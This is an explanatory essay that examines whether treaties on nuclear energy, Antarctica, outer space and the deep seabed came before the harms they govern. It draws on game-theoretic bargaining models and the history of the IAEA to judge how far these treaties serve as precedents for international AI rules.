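# Treaties made before the harm: nuclear energy, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed as precedents for AI

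## The four regimes and how early they really were

An anticipatory agreement is one that states make before the harm or activity it governs has occurred on a significant scale. Most international rules come later. Governments wrote the first convention on safety at sea in 1914, for example, after the Titanic had sunk. The exceptions usually cited are four regimes from the second half of the twentieth century, covering civilian nuclear energy, Antarctica, outer space and the minerals of the deep seabed. A regime here means a treaty together with the bodies and later rules that grew up around it.

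People who want international rules for advanced AI often point to these four agreements. If states could settle the legal status of the Moon before anyone had stood on it, perhaps they could also agree on limits for AI systems that nobody has built yet. The strength of the comparison depends partly on how early the four agreements really were, and three of them came later than their reputation suggests.

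### What the agreements cover

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. One organisation does both jobs because the two uses share their materials. A reactor that makes electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. The Agency's safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

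The Antarctic Treaty applies to everything south of 60 degrees South. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) lists its main provisions: no military bases or manoeuvres, no nuclear tests or radioactive waste, freedom of research, a right of inspection, and a freeze on territorial claims. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and some claims overlap. Other countries, including Japan, recognise none of the claims.

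The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming the Moon or any other part of space, and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Its drafters partly modelled it on the Antarctic Treaty, so the two share a good deal of content, as Margaret Race of the SETI Institute finds in *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection* (2011).

The seabed regime is Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a treaty that mostly deals with other subjects. Part XI covers minerals on the ocean floor far from any coast, mainly potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. It declares these minerals the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to humanity as a whole and are managed internationally, with the benefits shared. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) issues licences and writes the mining rules.

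Space and the deep seabed are areas beyond national jurisdiction, which no state owns or governs alone. At sea, such an area begins where the rights of coastal states end. The International Seabed Authority's domain covers around 54 per cent of the total area of the oceans, according to its *About ISA*. Antarctica fits the category awkwardly because seven governments claim parts of it. Nuclear energy does not fit because reactors stand on national territory, and IAEA inspectors enter only with the host state's consent.

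### From signature to force

A treaty has several dates. Negotiators first adopt a text. Governments then sign it, which shows that they intend to join but does not usually bind them to its duties. To ratify it, each government then obtains whatever approval its constitution requires (in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate) and deposits a formal document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A state that missed the signing can normally join later, by accession. The treaty enters into force, and begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once the number of states required by its text have done so.

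The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, was approved, signed and ratified quickly. Eighty-two states attended the conference that approved it in October 1956, and seventy signed on the 26th, the first day possible. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called the unanimous support "a truly remarkable result" for a subject so close to national security. The IAEA's *List of Member States* records that the Statute required eighteen ratifications, and it had them nine months after signing opened. The Antarctic Treaty was stricter, requiring all twelve signatories to ratify. That took nearly nineteen months, until June 1961, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. The space treaty required only five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. UNCLOS required sixty, followed by a year's wait. It took almost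 twelve years to enter into force, and by then states had also rewritten much of Part XI in a separate agreement because the industrial countries would not accept the original terms.

| Regime | What states feared or hoped for | Signed | In force | Main body | Parties now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy (IAEA Statute) | Cheap power; diversion of civilian material to bombs | 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | IAEA | 182 |
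| Antarctica (Antarctic Treaty) | Military bases, nuclear tests, fighting over claims | 1 December 1959 | 23 June 1961 | Consultative Meetings | 58 |
| Outer space (Outer Space Treaty) | Nuclear weapons in orbit; claims to the Moon | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | None of its own; a UN committee discusses it | 118 |
| Deep seabed (UNCLOS, Part XI) | Mineral wealth, and a scramble for it | 10 December 1982; rewritten 28 July 1994 | 16 November 1994 | ISA | 172 |

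The last column leaves out some differences. RTP's *Timor-Leste adere à Convenção sobre Munições de Fragmentação* (2026) reported that IAEA membership rose to 182 in September 2026, when the Agency's General Conference admitted Timor-Leste. Admission takes effect only when the new member deposits its papers, and by 24 November the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) no longer marked Timor-Leste as a non-member. Of the 58 parties to the Antarctic Treaty, only the 29 that do substantial research there make decisions. Some states in the seabed total have joined the Convention but not the 1994 agreement that rewrote Part XI, and the United States has joined neither. Speaking as the ISA's Secretary-General in *Thirty-sixth Meeting of States Parties to UNCLOS*, Carvalho (2026) counted 172 parties to the Convention and 155 to the 1994 agreement.

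A state joining a treaty may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a term as it applies to that state, and other parties may object. Colombia attempted something similar when it ratified the Outer Space Treaty in March 2024. It declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth, belongs to Colombia, although Article II says that space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists ten governments that rejected the declaration during 2025, including the United States in April and Russia in May, so the two original rivals still read the treaty the same way on this point.

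The same register shows Latvia and Malaysia joining in 2025. The UN's space office (UNOOSA) counted 116 parties at the start of that year in its *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), so the table lists 118.

### How much had already happened

The IAEA is the hardest of the four to describe as early. American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki eleven years before states signed its Statute in 1956. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and by 1956 both superpowers had moved on to thermonuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear power had also just begun. A small Soviet reactor at Obninsk started feeding a power grid in 1954, and Queen Elizabeth II opened Britain's Calder Hall station on 17 October 1956, nine days before the signing. Calder Hall made both electricity for the public and plutonium for British warheads,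 so the overlap between civilian and military uses that safeguards would have to cover already existed.

Shots had already been fired in Antarctica. On 1 February 1952 a British party was landing stores at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, to rebuild a base that had burned down a few years earlier. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed that stretch of coast. Argentine sailors on shore fired a machine gun over the heads of the British, hitting nobody, and the British went back to their ship. The governor of the Falkland Islands then sailed south in a warship with marines aboard, the landing went ahead, and the Argentine government explained that its commander had exceeded his orders. A year later Britain landed marines on Deception Island, where they tore down Argentine and Chilean huts and arrested two Argentines. The United States had also held a large military exercise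 in Antarctica, a naval expedition of more than 4,000 men in the summer of 1946–47.

These were small clashes, nowhere near the scale of Hiroshima, but they gave the negotiators of 1959 evidence for their worries about rival claims.

Space was already in use when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a decade both superpowers were photographing each other from orbit, people had flown in space, and unmanned probes from each side had landed softly on the Moon. Race describes treaty discussions that reflected military worries and also a desire to establish "freedom of international space" as a precedent, to head off tensions over legal restrictions on orbiting satellites. Governments were using that freedom every day by then, which is probably why they wanted to protect it.

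Nuclear weapons had also exploded in space. The largest explosion was Starfish Prime, an American test on 9 July 1962, in which a weapon of about 1.4 megatons went off some 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The pulse of radio energy put out street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. The blast did more lasting damage by leaving electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Over the following months this artificial radiation belt disabled several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in space. The worst known harm from such weapons in space had therefore already occurred, and a treaty already addressed it, more than three years before the Outer Space Treaty.

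The seabed regime is the only one of the four that entirely preceded the activity it governs. Mining companies had raised trial loads of nodules from the Pacific in the late 1970s, enough to show that the machinery could work, but nobody had mined commercially when UNCLOS opened for signature in 1982. As of April 2026, neither an international organisation nor the United States had authorised deep-seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction (Congressional Research Service 2026). The ISA had 31 exploration contracts in force that spring, which allow companies to survey and test, while its Council was still working through 32 unresolved issues in the draft mining rules.

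### Before which harm?

Whether a treaty came "before the harm" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which harm is meant. Three states had already tested nuclear weapons when the IAEA's Statute was signed. But the Statute preceded the spread of reactors around the world (more than 415 power reactors operate today, according to ABC 17 News), and that spread gave many more governments the chance to develop a weapon from a civilian programme.

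The Antarctic Treaty came before any war over the territorial claims, and before any nuclear explosion or lasting military build-up on the ice. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, calls Antarctica the world's first denuclearised zone and its only demilitarised continent. Denuclearisation is the clearer case of anticipation, because there were no nuclear weapons in Antarctica to remove, whereas navies had been visiting for years. The Outer Space Treaty came before any state had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit or tried to annex lunar ground, and two and a half years before people first walked on the Moon. Part XI came before any profits from seabed mining and before any damage that mining may do to life on the ocean floor.

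In the first three cases, states had already seen what nuclear weapons do and wanted to keep them from spreading to more countries, to Antarctica or into orbit. Only the seabed negotiators had to write rules for an industry that did not exist. Their agreement took twelve years to enter into force and had to be rewritten before it did. Some prior experience of harm may help, but four cases cannot establish that. The seabed agreement may instead have struggled because Part XI tried to share out money, which the space and Antarctic treaties did not.

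Another difficulty with all four regimes is that people remember them because states reached agreement. Race's comparison opens with the judgement that the Antarctic Treaty has succeeded "by almost any measure". That is fair, but a set of treaties chosen because they came into being cannot show how often early attempts work out. The count also has to include the failures. The Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Most of the claimant states turned down an American scheme of 1948 for joint rule over Antarctica. States negotiated the Antarctic minerals convention of 1988 but never brought it into force. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is in force but had only 17 parties at the start of 2025.

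Those failures concern the same subjects as the successes and largely the same governments, so acting early was not enough, and neither was choosing a remote place with few people in it. Four failures and four successes also don't imply a success rate of one half. Proposals that died before anyone drafted a text leave little trace, so the true number of failures is surely higher. The successes are not independent either, because the space treaty took so much from the Antarctic one. Part XI is also hard to classify. It is a success if judged by its 172 parties, but the version opened for signature in 1982 never took effect in its original form.

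## Why states may agree more easily before they know who will gain

A government that signs an anticipatory agreement binds itself before it knows what the rules will make it give up. Some political scientists and economists see this uncertainty as a reason to sign rather than wait. Governments that cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt them have no special interests to defend, so each judges the rule by how it would work on average. The argument works for some kinds of uncertainty, but economists who modelled it found that under other kinds, waiting does no harm or even helps.

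### Bargaining behind a veil

Oran Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why governments succeed in setting up institutions for some shared problems but fail for others that look similar. Young, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thought the usual explanations relied too heavily on a dominant power that imposes order, or on rational states that reach any deal that benefits them all. He proposed a model called institutional bargaining, in which the parties negotiate the rules for a whole activity and no majority can impose the result, because a state that dislikes it can stay out.

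Rules of this kind last for decades and apply to situations that none of the negotiators has thought of. A government can estimate what one shipment of uranium is worth to it, but not what forty years of rules on the uranium trade will be worth, because by the end it may be a seller, a buyer or neither. Young calls this condition the veil of uncertainty, a term he took from *The Reason of Rules*, a 1985 book on constitutions by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. The book argues that people who cannot foresee their own position will agree to rules whose results they could accept in any position.

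The phrase "veil of uncertainty" echoes the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, their talents or their place in society, so none of them can tilt the principles in their own favour. Young explained in a note to *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) that participants behind a veil of uncertainty do know their roles, but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. The seven governments with claims in Antarctica, for example, knew that they had claims. Negotiators can therefore be more uncertain about one subject than another, and their uncertainty can lift while the talks are still going on. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether a particular negotiation took place behind a veil of uncertainty.

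Young thought states needed more than ignorance to reach agreement, and he expected shocks to help. He pointed to the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, after which governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within months. This example is in some tension with a theory of early agreement, because a disaster gives everyone new information. But that information is mostly about how bad the harm can be, and states may still not know which of them will suffer it next time.

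### Three countries and a shared atmosphere

Young made his case in words. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, built a model of it with three countries that share a pollution problem. Each country chooses how much pollution to cut. A cut made anywhere benefits all three, while the country that makes it bears the whole cost. That cost rises with the square of the amount, so each further unit is dearer than the one before. With costs scaled to keep the arithmetic simple, a country's payoff is

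*b* × (total cuts by all three countries) − ½ × (its own cut)²

where *b* is what one unit of cuts, made by anyone, is worth to that country. Costs are the same for everyone, but the values of *b* differ. There are three possible values, each country is equally likely to draw any of them, and no two countries draw the same one. So the countries know from the start how much a unit of cuts is worth to the three of them together, but not whose share will be large.

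The countries then move in two stages. First, each decides whether to join an agreement. Then the members choose the cuts that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. An outsider cuts until the next unit would cost more than its own *b*, while a member cuts until the next unit would cost more than the sum of all the members' *b*'s. Members therefore cut much more than outsiders, who benefit from the members' cuts without paying for them. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

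Na and Shin compared talks held before the countries learn their values with talks held afterwards. To illustrate why the timing matters with invented numbers, let the three values be 1, 2 and 3.

Before any country knows its own value, each expects the average, 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − ½ × 36 = 18. If one country left, it would cut only 2 units and the other two would cut 4 each, for a total of 10. The country that left would expect 2 × 10 − ½ × 4 = 18, the same as if it had stayed, so it would gain nothing by leaving.

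Now let the countries learn their values first.

| Country | Value of one unit | Payoff if all three cooperate | Payoff if it leaves and the other two cooperate | Payoff if all act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Middle benefit | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| High benefit | 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 6 | 54 | | 29 |

The low-benefit country gets nothing from full cooperation, because it pays for 6 units of cuts and places little value on the result. It does better outside. The other two can't hold together either: in an agreement of two the middle country would get 9.5, and it gets 10 if everyone acts alone. So nobody cooperates, and the payoffs add up to 29 instead of 54. (If the values were closer together, say 1.9, 2 and 2.1, two countries could keep an agreement going, but the lowest would still leave.)

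A country that does not yet know its value has a one-in-three chance of being in each row of the table. Its expected payoff is 18 from early talks and slightly under 10 from late ones. Learning the facts first therefore reduces the average country's payoff by almost half, even though the facts are true and free. Na and Shin conclude that the social value of better scientific information "may well be negative" in such circumstances.

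A small part of the loss does not depend on who joins. If all three countries act alone without knowing their values, each cuts 2 units and the payoffs add up to 30. If they act alone and know their values, they cut 1, 2 and 3 units. The total is still 6, but it costs more because the third unit in one country costs more than a second unit in another would have.

The early agreement is more fragile than the totals suggest. A country gets 18 whether it joins or not, and Finus and Pintassilgo assume in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* that an indifferent country joins. With a fourth country, the tie disappears and a country does better by leaving. The agreement also depends on nobody leaving later. Once the low-benefit country learns its value, it gets a payoff of 0 if it stays and would gain 10.5 by leaving. Real treaties often permit this. A party can leave the Outer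 Space Treaty, for example, on one year's notice. Uncertainty about who will gain may therefore help to explain why states sign, but it gives them no reason to stay once they find out.

### What a reluctant state would have to be paid

Na and Shin's model shows which agreements hold together, but it does not measure how hard they are to reach. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, proposed measuring this difficulty for two countries by the smallest side payment that would make the jointly best deal acceptable to both. Kolstad acknowledges that governments rarely pay each other cash to sign. The payment represents whatever would win over a reluctant party, including concessions on other subjects. In one of his examples, the talks between the United States and Canada over the Columbia River, Canada received attractive terms on developing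 the river basin in exchange for better support on defence.

In Kolstad's model, each of two countries has a benefit per unit of cuts that is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. If their costs are equal, the countries are identical before the draw, so both expect to gain from the best joint deal and neither needs compensation. After the draw, one country's benefit may be 0.3 and the other's 0.9. The deal would then commit the first country to heavy cuts that mostly benefit the second, and it would refuse without compensation. On these assumptions, one of the two countries would need compensation about seven times in ten. The expected payment is therefore larger once the benefits are known, and Kolstad finds that this also holds when costs are unequal.

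Unequal costs complicate agreement. If one country can cut pollution for less than half of what it costs the other, the best joint plan gives it so much of the work that it needs a payment even before either country knows how much it will benefit. Uncertainty about benefits does not remove this problem, because both countries can already see the difference in costs. The same would apply to any treaty on a new technology, since governments may not know who will profit in thirty years but still know which of them has the engineers today.

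### Which kind of ignorance helps

In Na and Shin's model, countries know the total benefit but not how it will be shared. Finus and Pintassilgo also tested the reverse case, in which countries know they will benefit equally but not by how much. The veil does not help in that case. The agreement has three members whether countries negotiate before or after they learn the size of the benefit, and total payoffs are higher when they know it before deciding how much to cut emissions. Otherwise they cut too much if the problem turns out to be small, or too little if it turns out to be large. Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the veil may be good if uncertainty about the distribution of the gains is larger than uncertainty about their level.

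This partly settles an older disagreement about whether uncertainty helps or hinders cooperation. The economist Richard Cooper studied a century of international public health agreements and concluded that governments do not cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain. Keisuke Iida reached a similar result in 1993 for agreements on economic policy. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, points out that Iida was writing about uncertainty common to all the players, whereas Young had in mind uncertainty about who gains and who loses. In practice governments face both kinds at once and can treat uncertainty as a reason either to wait or to act. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, he cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The European Commission considered the same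 gaps that year and concluded that delay was dangerous.

Even where uncertainty about who will gain helps states agree, it doesn't help much. With four or more countries and no side payments, Finus and Pintassilgo find that talks held before countries know who will gain produce an agreement of three members, and talks held afterwards produce an agreement of two. One extra member, in a world of some 190 states, is far too few to explain a treaty with more than a hundred parties. However, a treaty needs fewer members to be worth having if only a few countries are capable of the activity it covers.

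They also examined a compromise between early and late talks, in which countries commit to join before they know the facts and decide the size of their cuts afterwards. Without side payments, this never did worse than negotiating everything after the facts were known. When the uncertainty was about which countries would face high costs, it did better than either early or late talks. The closest diplomatic equivalent is a treaty that fixes the members and principles early and leaves the detailed rules to later meetings.

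Payments between countries can also change the outcome. In the illustration above, the high-benefit country gets 36 from full cooperation and 22.5 if it leaves. It could give 11 to the low-benefit country and both would be better off inside, so all three would stay even with the facts known. *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita, 2005) extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and allows such payments. Its results depend on what the others do when one country leaves. If the whole agreement then collapses and everyone acts alone, full participation is stable whether talks come before or after countries learn who will gain. If the others carry on, full participation fails in early talks among four or more countries. In late talks it can survive, but only if the countries are very different.

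Fujita gives two examples with four countries in which full cooperation yields a total payoff of 2. Where the countries' shares of the benefit are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, keeping them all in would require payoffs totalling 2.25, so no division of the total is enough. Where the shares are 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent, only 1.95 is required, and the country with the most to gain can pay the others to stay. Fujita concludes that stability depends on side payments and a rule for punishing departures, and that the timing of talks has no significant effect on it. Finus and Pintassilgo give timing somewhat more weight, but once they allow payments, late talks can do better than early ones. With nine or more countries, late talks produce larger agreements, and with ten or more they also produce higher total payoffs.

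All these models treat governments as indifferent to risk, which few governments are. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, assume that countries dislike risk. They find that uncertainty may increase participation when countries contribute to something good, but tends to reduce it when they are trying to limit something bad. Most rules in the space and Antarctic treaties are restraints, so this result, if it applies to them at all, counts against the idea that a veil of uncertainty makes agreement easier.

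### Why a lasting deal can be harder to strike

In the models described so far, countries either join a treaty or stay out, and none of them holds up the talks to get better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts with a bargaining problem. The parties can usually choose among many possible treaties that would each leave everyone better off than no treaty, but they rank them differently, and cheating becomes a danger only after they have settled on one.

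Earlier theorists had concentrated on cheating and how the "shadow of the future" could prevent it. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time, and care about those future dealings, can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Two states may leave each other's spy satellites alone, for example, because each could shoot back. Fearon modeled bargaining and enforcement together and found that a long shadow of the future also makes agreement harder to reach. If a deal will last fifty years, a state that wins slightly better terms benefits from them for fifty years. Each side then has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers, and agreement comes late or not at all. Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the fear of cheating does.

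If states bargain harder over longer treaties, that is a serious problem for Young's argument, because a treaty's long life is supposed to help create the veil of uncertainty. The two effects can coexist, though. A state holds out only if it can tell which version of the rules would favour it. Until then, it has no reason to fight over the rules, even if they will last fifty years. Once it can tell, a longer treaty gives it more reason to hold out. If this is right, a lasting treaty should be easiest to make very early and hardest to make just after governments have begun to see who will win.

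### Six conditions to look for

Together with the wider literature on how regimes form, these pollution models suggest six hypotheses, set out below, about when early agreement is possible. They are not forecasts for the four regimes, because pollution is a poor stand-in for military bases in Antarctica or weapons in orbit. Four regimes are too few to separate the effects of six conditions by counting cases. The better evidence is what governments knew at the time and what they argued about.

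1. The winners are unknown. Governments cannot predict which of them would gain from the activity, or from a particular rule about it. Not knowing whether the activity will ever be worth anything is a different kind of ignorance and, on Finus and Pintassilgo's results, gives early talks no advantage. The hypothesis is in trouble wherever governments could see who stood to gain and agreed anyway.

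2. The activity has little value at present, so that accepting limits costs nobody much income or military advantage today. This could work in both directions. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, describe a first stage in which an issue has to climb high enough on the international agenda for governments to bother with it, and something that is worth nothing yet may never get there.

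3. Few states are decisive, meaning that only a handful could wreck the agreement by staying out. Levy and colleagues report that regimes with many participants are harder to create, and that two decades or more can pass between an issue's first appearance and a deal, as happened with Antarctica. The number of signatories is a bad guide here, since the Outer Space Treaty could enter into force without any of them except the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

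4. Verification is easy. How much this matters depends on the temptation to cheat. Where each state would gain by breaking a rule that the others keep, agreements need clear prohibitions and often an organisation to collect information, according to a review by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), *Interests, Power, Knowledge*. Where states only need to settle on the same standard, as with the allocation of radio frequencies, a state that departs from it does so in public and there is little to inspect.

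5. No private users are entrenched. A government negotiates with its own companies and voters as well as with other governments. A firm that has already sunk money into an activity will press its government to protect the investment. It also thins the veil, because its government now has a fair idea of which side of the rules it will be on.

6. States that accept restraint get something for it. This is the side payment of the economic models, in whatever currency the parties can agree on. It should matter most where one state is content with things as they are and the others have to win it over, a situation in which, as Hasenclever and colleagues explain, only threats or promises will do. After the Second World War the United States wanted its allies to stop selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and it tied their cooperation to Marshall Plan aid. If the hypothesis is correct, bargains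 of this kind should turn up in the treaties that asked the most of states with something to give up.

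## The IAEA: nuclear help in exchange for inspection

The IAEA best illustrates the sixth condition, that states get something for accepting restraint. Governments that let in its inspectors could obtain reactors, fuel and training in return. American officials had first proposed a much more ambitious plan in 1946, under which an international authority would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, including the United States.

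### The Baruch Plan

The idea came from a committee that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal led for the State Department early in 1946, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. Fischer, an IAEA official for more than twenty years who later wrote the Agency's history, quotes the committee's most radical conclusion, that inspection of nuclear programmes that governments otherwise ran as they liked "will not be an adequate safeguard". An inspector who finds a government running a uranium plant still has to work out what the plant is for, whereas if only an international body may run such plants, any national plant is itself a violation.

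The committee therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium and thorium mine and to run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments would keep the harmless activities under licence. The scheme depended on uranium being scarce. In 1946 only a few deposits seemed rich enough for weapons (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*), so international ownership of the mines looked feasible.

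Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept international ownership and added penalties. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

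Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw nuclear weapons by treaty and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would turn to inspection only after that. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Each country proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its uranium deposits and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then broke down, only the United States would have the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy the only existing bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was building them.

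On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. But the American side did not compromise either. Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also blamed Washington for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

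In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspection of national nuclear programmes, including its own and America's. Fischer considers the scheme somewhat similar to the one most states accepted twenty years later. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal because they found the controls inadequate. It is hard to tell whether the Soviet offer was sincere. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned the previous autumn that his country's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

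The veil of uncertainty was thin in these talks because one state had the bomb, another was building one, and each could see which order of steps would favour it.

### From a pool of uranium to a Statute

After the plan failed, the United States tried to preserve its nuclear monopoly. Congress banned sharing nuclear technology in 1946, and the American, British and Canadian governments tried to buy up the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. By 1953 this policy was failing too. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, prospectors were finding more uranium, and American companies feared losing civilian markets to British and Canadian competitors.

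In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and plutonium to a common pool, which a new agency would distribute to other countries for electricity, farming and medicine. If the superpowers contributed enough, neither would have the material left for a surprise knock-out attack. They could begin without first agreeing on inspection of each other's weapons plants, the issue over which Baruch's plan had failed.

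In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich describes the American proposal as an effort to share civilian technology and stop the spread of weapons, but also to draw public attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy and to shape the new world order.

The Soviet Union at first objected that an agency that spread power reactors would also spread the means of making bombs. It wanted nuclear weapons banned before such an agency was set up, as it had in 1946, but in September 1954 it agreed to discuss the two subjects separately. In April 1955 the United States told Moscow that the talks would go ahead with or without it. In July the Soviet Union said it would take part and promised the future agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material.

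Joining gave Moscow contact with foreign scientists and a say in an organisation that its rival would otherwise have dominated. In return, it gave way on several points besides the weapons ban. Bechhoefer and Stein record that Moscow wanted communist China admitted, a three-quarters majority for financial decisions, and no compulsory role for the International Court of Justice. The final Statute left China out, set the majority at two-thirds and sent unsettled disputes to the Court.

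Eight governments had written the first draft: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Nearly all of them had either advanced nuclear technology or uranium to sell. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil then joined the group, and in April 1956 the twelve agreed on the text that went to the full conference that autumn.

Safeguards took up about half of the debates there, and India led the opposition. Under the draft, inspectors would go only to countries that asked the Agency for help. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were unlikely to ask, so the states with bombs would escape the inspection they were designing for everyone else. India also objected to the Agency keeping account of ordinary uranium and to its sweeping right to decide what happened to the plutonium from a recipient's reactors. India argued that the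 Agency could use these powers to interfere in a country's economy forever.

The compromise kept the accounting of uranium but let states retain as much plutonium as they could use in research or in reactors they already had or were building. They would deposit the rest with the Agency and could ask for it back when they had a use for it. India therefore accepted inspection in principle and won a right to keep plutonium. It used plutonium in a nuclear explosion eighteen years later, though the material came from a reactor outside the inspection system.

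Poorer countries mostly wanted power stations and a share in running the Agency. The governments with nuclear material to supply had drafted a statute with a strong Board of Governors, on which they expected to sit. At the conference, the other countries won more authority for the General Conference, where every member has one vote. This included the right to approve the choice of Director General. The United States got safeguards and a wider market for its technology, but gave up much of its secrecy and dropped its demand for international ownership.

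### How the exchange works

The Statute ties inspection to individual projects. A government that wants a research reactor, for example, asks the Agency for help and explains the purpose. The Board examines the plan and can approve it by majority vote, so no government has a veto. The requesting government then signs an agreement not to use the help "in such a way as to further any military purpose" and to accept safeguards on the project. The Agency arranges the supply of fuel and equipment, usually from another member. It also reviews the reactor's design and requires operating records that account for the nuclear material.

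Inspectors compare those records with the material itself. The IAEA's Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material or equipment. Bechhoefer and Stein judged these powers unprecedented, but the powers apply only to the project. A state does not accept safeguards by joining the Agency, and under the Statute alone, a member that builds a second reactor with its own resources need not let inspectors see it.

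An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the government to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off aid and demand the material back, but recovering it depends on the cooperation of the government that misused it. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or force, and its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

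The Agency judges how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but a bomb can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some physicists think a skilled designer would need less than that.

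The accounting resembles a stock check in a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 70. It should have 180 left. If inspectors measure only 178, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and instruments are imprecise, so a gap of 2 kilograms may have an innocent explanation. A gap of 8 kilograms would be one significant quantity.

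Large plants are much harder to check in this way. A big reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. An uncertainty of 1 per cent in the measurements would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

### Forty years of added powers

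The Agency had little to inspect when it opened in 1957. Fischer's *Looking back* lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it: shrinking the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, distributing that material for power stations, applying safeguards, and acting as a clearing house for nuclear information. By 1957, none was likely to start soon. The disarmament scheme was dead, and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined. Nuclear material was so plentiful that few countries would have wanted the Agency's supply, even if it had had one. Scientists had already revealed most of the secrets of civilian nuclear technology at a UN conference in Geneva in 1955.

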